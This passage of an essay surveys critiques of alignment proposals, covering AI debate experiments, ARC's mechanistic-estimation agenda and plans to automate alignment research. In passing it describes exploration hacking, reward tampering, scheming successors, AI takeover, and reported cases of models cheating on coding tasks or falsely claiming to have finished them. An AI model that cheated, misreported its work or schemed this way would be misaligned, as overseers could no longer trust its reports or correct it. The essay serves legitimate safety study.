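*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else a developer would need to prove. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper's safety case concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company. The AI works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre.

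The argument has four parts. The AI has learned to play the debate game well, playing well means giving correct answers most of the time, the AI stays that accurate while people use it, and the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster. Several of the supporting claims have little or no evidence:

- Training can find the best strategies in a realistic time. The evidence comes from much simpler games.
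- The AI won't avoid trying certain good arguments during training so that training never rewards them. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and nobody has a robust way to rule it out.
- The arguments that matter are stable. Buhl and colleagues left the space for evidence blank.
- People's judgements don't have large systematic errors. Random mistakes should average out over many debates, but shared biases won't.
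- An AI that imitates the judges, to save their time, does so faithfully.
- People can reach the truth by breaking arguments into steps. An AI might know something only from experience with many examples, which is close to Christiano's worry about inaccessible information.

The developer also has to keep training the AI while people use it. This works only if a few mistakes can't do much damage before the next correction. An AI that could cause a catastrophe with a single action would need a different argument.

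Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch. The sketch is useful because a critic can point to a particular claim and ask for the missing evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes the whole approach, arguing that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after it is built, while established safety engineering considers hazards throughout a system's life.

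### Do debates help real judges?

A theorem can't show whether people are good enough judges, and the early experiments were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to write one argument for the right answer to a multiple-choice question and another for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't help judges who hadn't read the whole text.

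Parrish and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them. This was a fair test of the stronger version a proposer would most naturally ask for, because a real debate includes rebuttals. However, both experiments were about reading comprehension.

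Other versions of debate did better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hired human debaters, some of them through a university debate team, and gave them information that the judges didn't have. They compared debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues for an answer that is right only half the time. Judges were more accurate with debate and needed less information. More skilled debaters made debate work better and consultancy work worse, as the scheme's proposers would hope.

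*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters and also found that debate beat this kind of consultancy. Neither result contradicts Parrish and colleagues, who compared debate with no arguments at all, because debate can easily be better than an adviser who is wrong half the time without being better than no adviser.

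*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with both baselines, using weaker language models to judge stronger ones on reading, mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was assigned at random. Its advantage over letting the judge answer alone depended on the task. Buhl and colleagues report that the gains seen when debaters have extra information haven't carried over to debates where they have little or none. This matters because people worry about an AI that reasons better than its judge, not just one that has read a longer text.

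It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from debating. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with three forms of consultancy. The judges' accuracy was:

| Format | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |

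Debate beats single consultancy by 9 points on both easy and hard questions. But double consultancy, which also gives the judge a case for each side, is only 0.3 points behind debate on easy questions and 3.7 points behind on hard ones. Judges were also about as accurate after one turn of debate as after two. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from hearing both sides, while the theorems depend on the debaters' replies to each other.

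Later experiments made the baseline harder to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people could consult an AI that was free to argue for the answer it thought was right, a setup called open consultancy. Giving the judges extra help produced no overall advantage over open consultancy. The researchers also knew of no published test in which any such method had beaten it with human judges and a modern frontier model. An honest and accurate AI is hard to improve on, but debate is meant for cases where the AI may be dishonest or inaccurate.

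Debate looks more useful when people start out with wrong beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 on factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

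A developer would mostly use debate to produce rewards for training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests this use more directly and finds that debate can help a weaker judge score a stronger model's answers. It also summarizes a 2025 comparison of four games in which a weaker AI oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four games became less reliable as the stronger AI improved.

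### Did a better version work?

A proposer who said in 2020 that a better version of debate would escape obfuscated arguments was partly right. Prover-estimator debate escapes them when the honest side has a stable argument, and it keeps a dishonest prover from gaining an advantage when nobody has one. But Barnes and Christiano had already exempted arguments robust enough to survive a few flaws from their objection, and the later prover-estimator theorem shows how to use that exception efficiently. Their objection still applies to long arguments in which every step matters.

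The newer version also lacks one of the older repairs. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano let each debater question a saved copy of its opponent, which stopped debaters from changing the meaning of a word. Buhl and colleagues point out that prover-estimator debate has no such cross-examination, so Alice might use a word in different senses in different claims, and a judge who sees only the last claim wouldn't notice. They hope that a future version can combine the two repairs, because each objection has been answered separately but no existing version answers both.

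The experiments support the reply even less directly. Later debates helped judges where the short debates of 2022 had not, but the researchers also changed the baseline, the debaters and the information available to the judges. Most of the experiments came before prover-estimator debate, and the later ones don't show whether an AI can learn Bob's job.

A critic who wants to break debate now has a much clearer target than in 2018. They could pick an important question, perhaps from AI research, and argue that every convincing case for the right answer depends on too many delicate steps. The proposer could refute that by producing one stable argument that the AI can find, since the theorem doesn't require the others to be stable.

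## When are open details honest design room, and when do they shield a scheme?

Debate's proposers published their rules in 2018, before anyone had thought of stability, so no critic could have asked them which arguments were stable. Seven years later, the idea filled one of the gaps in their description. Other gaps stay open just as long and nobody ever fills them. A proposer's request for patience sounds the same in either case, so a critic needs another way to tell the two kinds of gap apart.

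### Rough plans and rough objections

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a 2022 essay by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, makes a good case for patience with informal plans. Demski thinks the Builder and Breaker game naturally starts with informal plans and objections and ends with formal ones, so Builder doesn't have to write out the mathematics of a hopeless plan.

On this view, if a critic raises a narrow technical objection, such as a missing condition in one step, the plan is probably plausible enough to deserve more detail. A critic who could describe a simple way for the whole plan to fail would presumably have done so.

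Demski admits that a critic may suspect that a whole plan is doomed but find only small faults in it. He thinks these are still worth reporting, because doing so improves the plan if the suspicion is wrong and rules out one version at a time if it is right. But a proposer can't tell from a list of small faults what the critic thinks of the plan as a whole, and would do well to ask.

Demski also wants critics to choose counterexamples that rule out as many similar plans as possible. His main example is an AI that works out how people give feedback and then aims for good feedback, as the human simulator does when it tells people what they would believe. This is a problem for almost every plan that relies on feedback. One proposed repair is to have people judge imaginary situations as well, including one where the AI tampers with its reward, but the AI might then manipulate the people judging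 them.

Demski means that feedback can't rule out an AI trained on it tampering with the feedback, not that the AI will certainly do so. He thinks a plan that relied on the AI tampering would be about as bad as one that relied on it not tampering.

Demski's best reason for leaving details open is that researchers have divided alignment into many smaller problems, but no specific plan combines the solutions. Somebody who settles on an exact definition too early may solve a problem that isn't part of the final plan. While the main concepts are still confused, he would rather state the smaller problems informally, so that several exact versions remain possible.

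### A detail that can stay open for good

Demski admires the quantilizer, an AI design with an open detail that nobody needs to fill. Most AI designs look for the action with the highest score, which may be something no person would ever do. A quantilizer starts with the actions a trusted person might take, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q, favouring those the person is more likely to take.

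Suppose q is 10%. The quantilizer is then at most ten times as likely as the person to take any particular action. So if the person would cause a catastrophe once in a million actions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 100,000, even if every catastrophic action has a high score. In general,

P(catastrophe, quantilizer) ≤ P(catastrophe, person) / q

This proof doesn't require a definition of "catastrophe". It could mean a war or a fire in the data centre, as long as the person would rarely cause one. The guarantee weakens as q shrinks. If q is one in a million, the limit in this example rises to 100%, which guarantees nothing. Demski likes this because it gives "too much optimization" an exact meaning. A developer would still have to build an AI that knows what the person might do, which is hard.

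A critic has no grounds to object that the proposer left "catastrophe" vague, because the argument holds for every meaning of the word that satisfies the argument's condition. Few open details are this harmless. The number of hours a judge spends on each case, for example, can determine whether a scheme works at all.

### Which settings would make it work?

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Demski's account that the game encourages researchers to give up a simple scheme whenever somebody mentions a speculative danger. He thought they replace it with something more complicated, hear about another danger, and end up exploring a tiny, convoluted subset of the possible schemes.

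Turner's example is a network that learns to predict and imitate, then gets rewarded for approaching diamonds but not other objects. Breaker points out that it may learn to chase the reward instead of diamonds. Turner conjectured that such a network wouldn't start with a detailed model of its own training, so the early rewards would strengthen its idea of a diamond and do little to reinforce a reward-chasing habit. He accepted that this might be wrong, but he wanted critics to ask "what parameter settings would make it be true or false" that the AI models its feedback, and not just conclude that simple reward training fails.

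Demski answered that Builder is free to make this argument. If Breaker uncovers a testable assumption, Builder can test it next. Researchers should also return to schemes they had set aside if the alternatives get stuck. Turner agreed that he was criticizing the game as he remembered people playing it, not its rules.

Demski doesn't require Builder to plan for every conceivable accident. If Builder assumes that at least one of ten coins will land heads, Breaker can reply that all ten may land tails. The chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which is too high if the result would be a catastrophe. With a billion coins, all tails is so unlikely that the objection isn't worth raising.

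Demski and Turner still disagreed about what an experiment could show. Demski expected that a large enough network would contain, by chance, some part that models its training, so developers would need rewards that strengthen the good part and not that one. A small network might have no such part, in which case testing it wouldn't reveal the problem. Turner thought this argument was wrong and replied that it would rule out every way of scoring an AI, even a perfect one.

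Demski said he would consider the worry about deceptive networks basically solved if somebody found a measure of simplicity that reliably excluded networks that model their training. He knew of people who had tried and failed to find one.

Turner's question helps both proposers and critics. A proposer who says only that some setting works gives the critic nothing to test. Turner's conjecture about what the network knows at the start is much more useful, because researchers can check it by looking inside a network. They may still disagree about whether the result applies to larger networks, but that is a smaller disagreement than the original one.

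### How vagueness protects a scheme

A vague scheme is easy to defend, because the proposer can answer every break with "not that version". The proposer can repeat this without learning anything or doing any work, while critics spend months on versions that nobody will accept as the real one.

The philosopher Karl Popper described the same problem in science. He thought a scientific theory should forbid something, so that an observation could show it to be false. But its supporters can always rescue it with an ad hoc change, one that only removes the contradiction. For example, someone who believes that all swans are white can see a black one and say it isn't really a swan. Popper accepted changes that made a theory easier to test and rejected those that made it harder.

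Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's in London, thought scientists were often right to keep a theory after a bad result. He described a research programme as a hard core that its supporters refuse to give up, surrounded by a protective belt of assumptions they are willing to adjust. For followers of Newton, the laws of motion and gravity were in the core, and the number of planets was in the belt.

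When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They worked out where the planet should be, and in 1846 they found Neptune there. When Mercury also strayed, Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune's position, proposed another new planet, called Vulcan. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's path with a different theory of gravity.

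Each repair added a new claim that could fail, so Lakatos would have respected both. But he also wanted some of the new claims to come true. In a story he invented, an astronomer blames an unseen planet for an anomaly. When a telescope can't find the planet, he blames a cloud of dust, and when a satellite can't find the dust, he blames a magnetic field. Each excuse is testable, but none leads to a discovery. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its repairs kept adding new claims and some of those claims came true, and degenerating if its supporters were only explaining away old failures.

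The core of an alignment scheme might be the belief that people can supervise a cleverer AI with help from other AIs. The belt would include the judges' working hours and the rules of a debate. Hibbard's requirement that his machine recognize people as accurately as any human does removes the objection about smileys, but a developer can't test it until somebody builds such a machine. The stability condition in debate is better because a critic can look for important questions that have no stable argument. A scheme can pass this part of the test and still be unsafe. Chor and Rivest suggested precise settings for their knapsack system, and someone broke them.

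A repair to an alignment scheme can be useful even if it predicts nothing surprising, just as a lock can be useful if all it does is keep burglars out. In this it differs from a repair to a scientific theory, such as adding a planet, which has to lead to a discovery. But a developer can't wait until a powerful AI exists to find out whether the repair works, so the repair must have some consequence that somebody can check earlier.

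Lakatos also didn't say how long supporters may keep trying. In 1815 the chemist William Prout suggested that the weights of all atoms were whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight, about 35.5 times hydrogen's, seemed to refute him for a century, until scientists found that chlorine is a mixture of atoms weighing about 35 and 37. Lakatos concluded that it can be reasonable to stick with a struggling programme if its supporters are honest about its record. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend replied that a rule without a deadline doesn't forbid anything. A proposer who wants more time to fill in the details can avoid this objection by setting a deadline.

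### Each side called the other vague

Critics can also use vagueness to protect their arguments. In 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI criticized a range of research in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. The hard bit he meant was the "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly start to work in many new areas and its good behaviour doesn't keep up. People's abilities grew enormously through culture and textbooks while their genes hardly changed, and an AI might likewise learn mostly in ways that its training doesn't control.

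Soares thought ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge would fail because the AI's way of thinking could change so quickly that a reporter trained on the old way would no longer work.

Christiano replied in the comments that this was too vague to help him. He listed four ways in which an AI might gain abilities outside ordinary training:

- It might search for good plans or theories internally.
- Patterns of thought might compete inside it, so that those that gain influence take over.
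- It might work out how to think better.
- It might invent and use new algorithms.

He found real problems in some of these cases but nothing that looked fatal. He asked Soares to describe what the AI would be computing when the reporter failed. He also acknowledged that Soares could reasonably call ARC's hopes for solving the problem too vague to be worth discussing.

A critic can always say that the dangerous case is one nobody has thought of. This is as hard to refute as a proposer's claim that some unknown version works. If Christiano had answered the four cases and then been told that a fifth would be worse, he would have been in the same position as a critic who keeps breaking versions of a scheme and being told that another one works.

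Researcher John Wentworth defended the vaguer style. He argued that turning a suspicion into a definite problem may be the hardest part of the work, and that people who study only problems they can already describe might never reach that part. He compared Christiano's attitude to having no opinion about an updated covid vaccine until a large clinical trial is complete.

Christiano replied that he wanted examples of schemes that fail because of the sharp left turn, not a formal statement. He didn't think there were any, since existing schemes fail for simpler reasons. He imagined an engineer trying to block a known way of intercepting messages, and a sceptic who objects that the real difficulty is that security is hard. The sceptic is right that security is hard, but the objection doesn't give the engineer anything to work on.

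One commenter summed up the dispute as Christiano wanting more concrete problems and Soares and Yudkowsky wanting more concrete solutions. Christiano disagreed, saying that ARC was writing down algorithms and looking for cases where they did the wrong thing, while Soares and Yudkowsky were vague about both problems and solutions. He guessed that they would accuse him of being precise about the parts that don't matter and pushing the difficulty into the parts he left vague.

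That accusation is worth checking for any scheme. It could be true even of one with a hundred pages of equations, because the amount of detail matters less than whether the scheme gives any detail about its hardest step.

### ARC's current plan

ARC now has a much more definite plan than it had in 2022. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC wants to analyse an AI's internal calculations to estimate how often the AI would cause a catastrophe, then train it until the estimate is acceptably small.

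Testing isn't enough to rule out catastrophes. ARC's *Competing with sampling* points out that if catastrophes are rare, finding them by trying random inputs is extremely slow. For example, if one input in a billion leads to a catastrophe, a developer who tries a million random inputs has a 99.9% chance of seeing none. An AI cleverer than the program checking for catastrophes may also fool it.

The plan has roughly these steps:

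1. Build estimators that calculate a network's average behaviour from its internal numbers, without relying on a sample of its outputs.
2. Watch the network during training, record any structure that forms, and give the record to the estimator as advice.
3. Learn what kinds of input the network will meet in the real world.
4. Write down a mathematical function that scores how good an outcome is.
5. If possible, detect when a result looks good for the wrong reasons.

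ARC has made most progress on the estimators. Its "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that for any type of network, some "mechanistic" estimator does at least as well as sampling on random examples. ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for one simple type of network whose internal numbers are random. It calculates the statistics of the first layer's outputs from those of the inputs, then continues through the network layer by layer.

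A problem about prime factors shows what "mechanistic" is supposed to mean. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find 520 even and 480 odd, for a total score of 40. Sampling divides 40 by 1,000 and gives 0.04, which assumes that the other billion numbers are like these. A mechanistic estimator assumes that the unchecked numbers average zero, so it divides 40 by 2³⁰ and gives about 0.00000004. The true average is very close to zero, so the mechanistic estimate is better here.

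ARC's rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, which is appealing if an AI might behave well only in tests. ARC also conjectures that, for every network, some mechanistic estimator does as well as sampling. But *A Mike's-Eye View* admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", and without that word the conjecture would be trivial, because sampling itself would count. To refute the conjecture, a critic would have to show that no mechanistic estimator works for some network, which is hard when nobody can say exactly which estimators are mechanistic. Researchers can still check whether a particular algorithm follows ARC's rule. The talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the conjecture might eventually supply a formal definition of what it means to understand a network's mechanism.

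### An excuse with a size limit

Random networks aren't dangerous, so ARC's plan depends on extending the estimators to trained ones. A trained network may behave very differently from the estimate. ARC assumes that any such difference has a structural reason, which somebody can give the estimator as advice. It calls this assumption the no-coincidence principle.

The principle could easily become the kind of excuse Popper disliked, because ARC could answer any wrong estimate by claiming that the right advice exists but nobody has found it. A limit on the length of the advice prevents this, because a critic can then argue that a network needs longer advice. A 2026 reply to one of ARC's critics, apparently written by Christiano, gave a rough limit. A network with a trillion adjustable numbers should need a single explanation of about the same size, plus a little extra for very specific questions.

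Cryptography also gives a reason to doubt that anyone can find the advice in a finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond what running it would. If someone scrambled a network this way, ARC's analysis would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC's answer is to watch the network from the start of training and record each piece of structure as it appears.

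This repair does well on Lakatos's test because it has consequences that could turn out badly. For instance, ARC might have to ask a company to start over when the company trained its base model years ago and may be willing only to adjust it.

*A Mike's-Eye View* admits that many of the ideas are half-baked and that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. It says that good small examples would be a big success and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". This is useful to admit, but the paper doesn't specify how much failure would count as a red flag.

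### A critic from inside

David Matolcsi worked on theory at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he says he left because he had become very sceptical of ARC's plans. He gives the ambitious version of those plans about a 0% chance of success, and recalls that his colleagues usually gave it 10–20%. ARC supported him in writing the critique and announced it on its blog.

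Matolcsi, a full-time ARC employee, had volunteered to explain ARC's plans to the public, but after more than a year he still couldn't describe them to Christiano's satisfaction. Yudkowsky, an outsider, had the same trouble with iterated amplification. If even an employee can't state a scheme correctly in its proposer's eyes, it's hard to blame critics for attacking the wrong version.

His biggest worry is about what ARC called empirical regularities. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of a fact about the world that it picked up from its training data, and nothing inside the network explains that fact. ARC therefore planned to accept some facts without further explanation. But somebody could also accept "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" as such a fact, and the explanation would then be useless for detecting deception.

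ARC also couldn't simply explain as much as possible. A network might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity causes both. A program that searched for deeper explanations could use up all its resources rediscovering Newton's theory and never get to the network's plans. ARC's usual answer was that the explanation only needs to cover what the AI has learned, but Matolcsi never understood how to turn that into a procedure.

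Matolcsi also noticed that ARC tended to postpone its hardest questions until it had solved the problem of empirical regularities, on which it was making little progress. His colleagues had grouped their worst problems under one heading and were working on something else. An open detail used this way shields the scheme, though the people using it needn't be dishonest, and Matolcsi doesn't suggest that his colleagues were.

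One ARC researcher replied that the best case for the work didn't depend on the full plan, because a theory of explanation that applied to neural networks would surely be useful for something. Matolcsi asked for an example that didn't involve empirical regularities. The researcher could easily have kept saying that something useful would turn up, but instead admitted to finding only one example, which wasn't compelling, and agreed that ARC couldn't avoid the question in any realistic use.

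The 2026 reply makes a bigger change. ARC now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system, and to accept facts without explanation only when they come from data about the world. For example, ARC should be able to calculate, more accurately than by playing out games, how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of beating a given opponent. Under the old plan, ARC might have accepted the value of a queen as a brute fact, but now it can't excuse a failure that way.

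The reply calls ARC's new answers "less ambiguous, more falsifiable", and this seems right. The change draws a clearer line between what ARC must explain and what it may accept, which Matolcsi had found missing. It also makes the plan more ambitious and easier to refute, which is how Popper thought a theory should change. It doesn't yet satisfy Lakatos's demand that some of the new claims come true. Matolcsi said he was no longer involved enough to respond to the update, so his critique can't be used to judge whether the new answers work.

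### What would count as failure?

Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), written when he came back to lead the organisation, reduces its plan to two bets. The first bet is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. Matolcsi had raised a possible exception, the Hadamard conjecture, which nearly all mathematicians believe although ARC could find no simple reason for it. The second bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. Christiano thinks this is less than 50% likely, and he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

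He also comes close to setting a deadline. He thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months. He says ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks. It would see success on AlgZoo, a collection of networks that do things like find the second-largest number in a list, as a huge milestone. ARC would also give up any method whose compute needs grow faster than those of training.

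These commitments apply to some parts of the plan much more than others:

| Step | How much is specified | What any version must achieve | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimators for random networks | An algorithm for one simple type and a conjecture about the rest | Match sampling without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour | A type of network that no mechanistic estimator can handle, though this is hard to prove without a definition |
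| Advice about trained networks | The rough size of the advice, but not its form | Explain trained networks as they grow, at a cost that keeps pace with training | Continued failure on small examples, or costs that grow faster than training |
| Real-world inputs | Simple cases, such as inputs with an unknown average | Separate facts about the world from the network's own calculations | Nothing definite |
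| A function that scores outcomes | Almost nothing | Reward good outcomes, not outcomes that only look good | Nothing definite |
| Detecting good results with bad causes | No well-defined conjecture | Notice when a network succeeds by an unusual route | Nothing definite |

A critic can reasonably ask whether the plan has moved the difficulty to the last two steps in the table. Those steps now have to solve the problem from ARC's 2021 report, which is how to tell a safe diamond from a perfect fake. *A Mike's-Eye View* calls the function that scores outcomes the most neglected part of the plan. Its writer can't explain how the detection step would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

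Christiano answers that explaining trained networks is the core of the problem, so ARC should find out whether it can do that before spending much time on the rest. He thinks ARC's estimator could warn people about any takeover they would recognise if they investigated it. He grants that detecting takeovers they wouldn't recognise even after investigating requires further philosophical work.

This order is sensible because if the first two steps fail, nobody will need the others. It also limits what ARC can claim along the way. Explaining every network in AlgZoo would be good evidence for the second bet, but those networks only do small, exactly defined tasks, none of which involves a camera that could be fooled.

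## Can a plan be broken if it leaves the details to later research or to AI?

ARC has postponed the steps of its plan that it understands least, but it has listed them. AI companies often postpone much more. In 2022, OpenAI announced that it would build an AI to do alignment research and help find methods for making later, more powerful AIs safe. A critic can't describe how those methods would fail, because nobody has invented them yet.

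### The challenge to publish plans

In December 2022, Yudkowsky and Soares praised OpenAI for publishing its plan, although they disagreed with it. Rob Bensinger, their colleague at MIRI, wrote a post on their behalf challenging Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had any plan, good or bad, even in secret.

MIRI wanted a plan much more concrete than a promise to build AGI and then be "particularly conscientious about safety", but it didn't ask for pseudocode. The plan could branch wherever the company expected to learn something important later. The company could also leave some details vague, since it might need to hide an insight that would help others build more powerful AI, or a step might rely on a good but strange idea that a public document can't explain properly. People who first hear a bad explanation of such an idea may never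 take it seriously.

The main reason to write a plan down is to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice conflicts between them, such as the one between the hours per judgment and the number of judgments in the 10,000-hour example. A written plan also helps a company see which later steps to change when it learns something new.

One commenter would have been very surprised if the companies had done very little strategic thinking, but less surprised if they had no agreed view or clear document. Either way, outside critics can't find flaws in a plan they can't read. Others thought MIRI should have shown the companies a draft first. Bensinger didn't want people to feel they needed permission to criticize AI companies, but he offered to publicize any replies, especially if they proved MIRI wrong.

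### OpenAI's plan to automate the research

OpenAI hoped to build an AI that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can. It argued that checking alignment research is much easier than producing it, especially when an AI helps with the checking. If so, the AI could produce many ideas and people could keep the good ones.

Critics doubted that checking an AI's alignment research would be easy. Specialists already disagree about whether training on human feedback is progress, and whether work on eliciting latent knowledge addresses the right problem. If they can't agree about their colleagues' research, they will probably struggle to judge an AI's. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, himself wrote that researchers largely disagree about what counts as progress on conceptual questions. He preferred to test methods on real systems. But today's systems may not reveal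 the failure that worries critics most, in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to take over.

Another objection was that an AI capable of alignment research could probably also help build more powerful AI. Leike accepted this, but he expected AI to speed up that work anyway, so he thought an alignment assistant might not change the overall pace. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI's plan would cause the speed-up, but it doesn't show that alignment research would keep up.

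A plan that leaves the details to AI could also fail if it needs an aligned AI before it can start. An AI that understands human values, advanced engineering and how to control a clever opponent may already be close to AGI. OpenAI acknowledged that the least capable AI that could help might be too dangerous to use unless somebody had already aligned it.

### What a critic can attack

Nobody needed to know what the AI would discover to make these objections. They concern parts of the plan that OpenAI had already chosen, or would have to choose whatever the AI discovered:

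| Part of the plan | What a critic can ask | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Does a step need something that only a later step provides? | The first research AI needs an alignment method that nobody has |
| Abilities | Can an AI do this research before it is too dangerous to use? | AI gets good at building AI but stays poor at alignment |
| Checking | How would people know that a solution works? | Reviewers keep accepting wrong solutions |
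| Response to failure | What will the company do if no solution appears? | Nothing would make it stop |

To show that a method no one has discovered yet will fail, a critic would need a break that applies to the whole family of methods. But a proposer who says the AI will find a method that escapes every objection is only repeating the claim that a better version exists.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a version of the plan that is definite enough to attack. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and their version goes roughly like this:

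1. Build AI agents that can do practical alignment work, such as running experiments, and confirm that they aren't scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of their own.
2. Use each generation of agents to gather evidence about whether the next one is safe, and gradually give the agents more of the research.
3. Hand over the main responsibility once the agents are better than people at every part of it.

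A critic can attack this sequence of steps without knowing what the agents will find. If one generation wrongly approves a scheming successor, that successor helps to assess the next generation. Suppose each assessment independently has a 95% chance of being right. The probability that ten in a row are right is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The proposer therefore needs assessments that are much more reliable than 95%, or a way to catch earlier mistakes.

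This version resembles plans by several researchers, including Leike, but isn't identical to any of them, so a proposer might call it a straw man. That objection would be weak, because the main argument against the plan depends only on people having to rely on research they can't judge well.

### Mistakes that reviewers don't notice

Bowkis and colleagues argue that a plan that leaves research to AI agents could fail because honest agents produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment. They set aside the possibilities that the agents sabotage the research or that nobody finds a solution. People who know they have no solution can decide not to build the next AI, but they will go ahead if they wrongly believe they have one.

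Some research tasks have clear answers, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. Others need judgment, and people's judgment may be wrong in a consistent way. For example, researchers might train a small AI to misbehave and study how to correct it. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about a far more powerful AI. Nobody can safely settle this by putting the powerful AI in charge of something important and seeing what it does.

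Scientists often misjudge evidence and recover. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to give it up. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because a company that trusts a wrong assessment could release a dangerous AI before anyone finds the mistake.

People make such mistakes too, but an AI's mistakes may be harder to find. Training on human approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. An agent may also make errors that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. It might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the AI under test that it is being tested.

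Many errors are currently easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task in 29% of samples. They expect errors to become harder to catch as people give agents work that is harder to check.

Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose agents write ten papers suggesting that a new AI isn't scheming, and each test would miss a scheming AI 30% of the time. If the tests fail independently, all ten miss it about 6 times in a million. But suppose they all rely on one theory of how AIs think, which has a 5% chance of being false, and none of them works if it is. The chance that all ten miss a scheming AI is now at least 5%, which is thousands of times higher. (These numbers are invented, but the example of a shared theory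 comes from Bowkis and colleagues.)

Bowkis and colleagues think that neither debate nor iterated amplification has a good way to recombine answers whose errors are related. A developer could instead train agents on an easier task, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing better tests. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agents may only learn to predict their results.

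The problem of combining evidence affects every version of the plan that needs a large body of uncertain research. A version could avoid it if a single experiment clearly settled whether the next AI was scheming. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense many papers into a few new ones that people could check. They argue only that the plan could fail, so they haven't broken it. But they have shown that a proposer needs to explain now how people will check the agents' research, because if the agents supplied that explanation later, nobody could tell whether it was right.

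### How well AI can already do the work

It is easier to test whether AI has the necessary abilities. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could correct ten known faults in other AIs, including deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests. In the main experiments the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the models they corrected were much smaller.

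For each fault, the experiment went like this:

1. Four agents write a survey of earlier research.
2. Five other agents read the survey and propose training methods. They can see one another's results.
3. A monitoring AI reads the code for each method. It rejects any method that copies behaviour from a stronger AI or uses the test questions.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
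5. A separate program scores the model, and the agent tries again, for up to 48 hours.

Three to five public tests measure each fault. The score on a test is the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the new model closes:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, which makes it hard for a method to do well while neglecting one of them. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. They also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

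Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. They also improved results on a test the agents never saw and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the corrected models did better than the originals in almost every case.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average.

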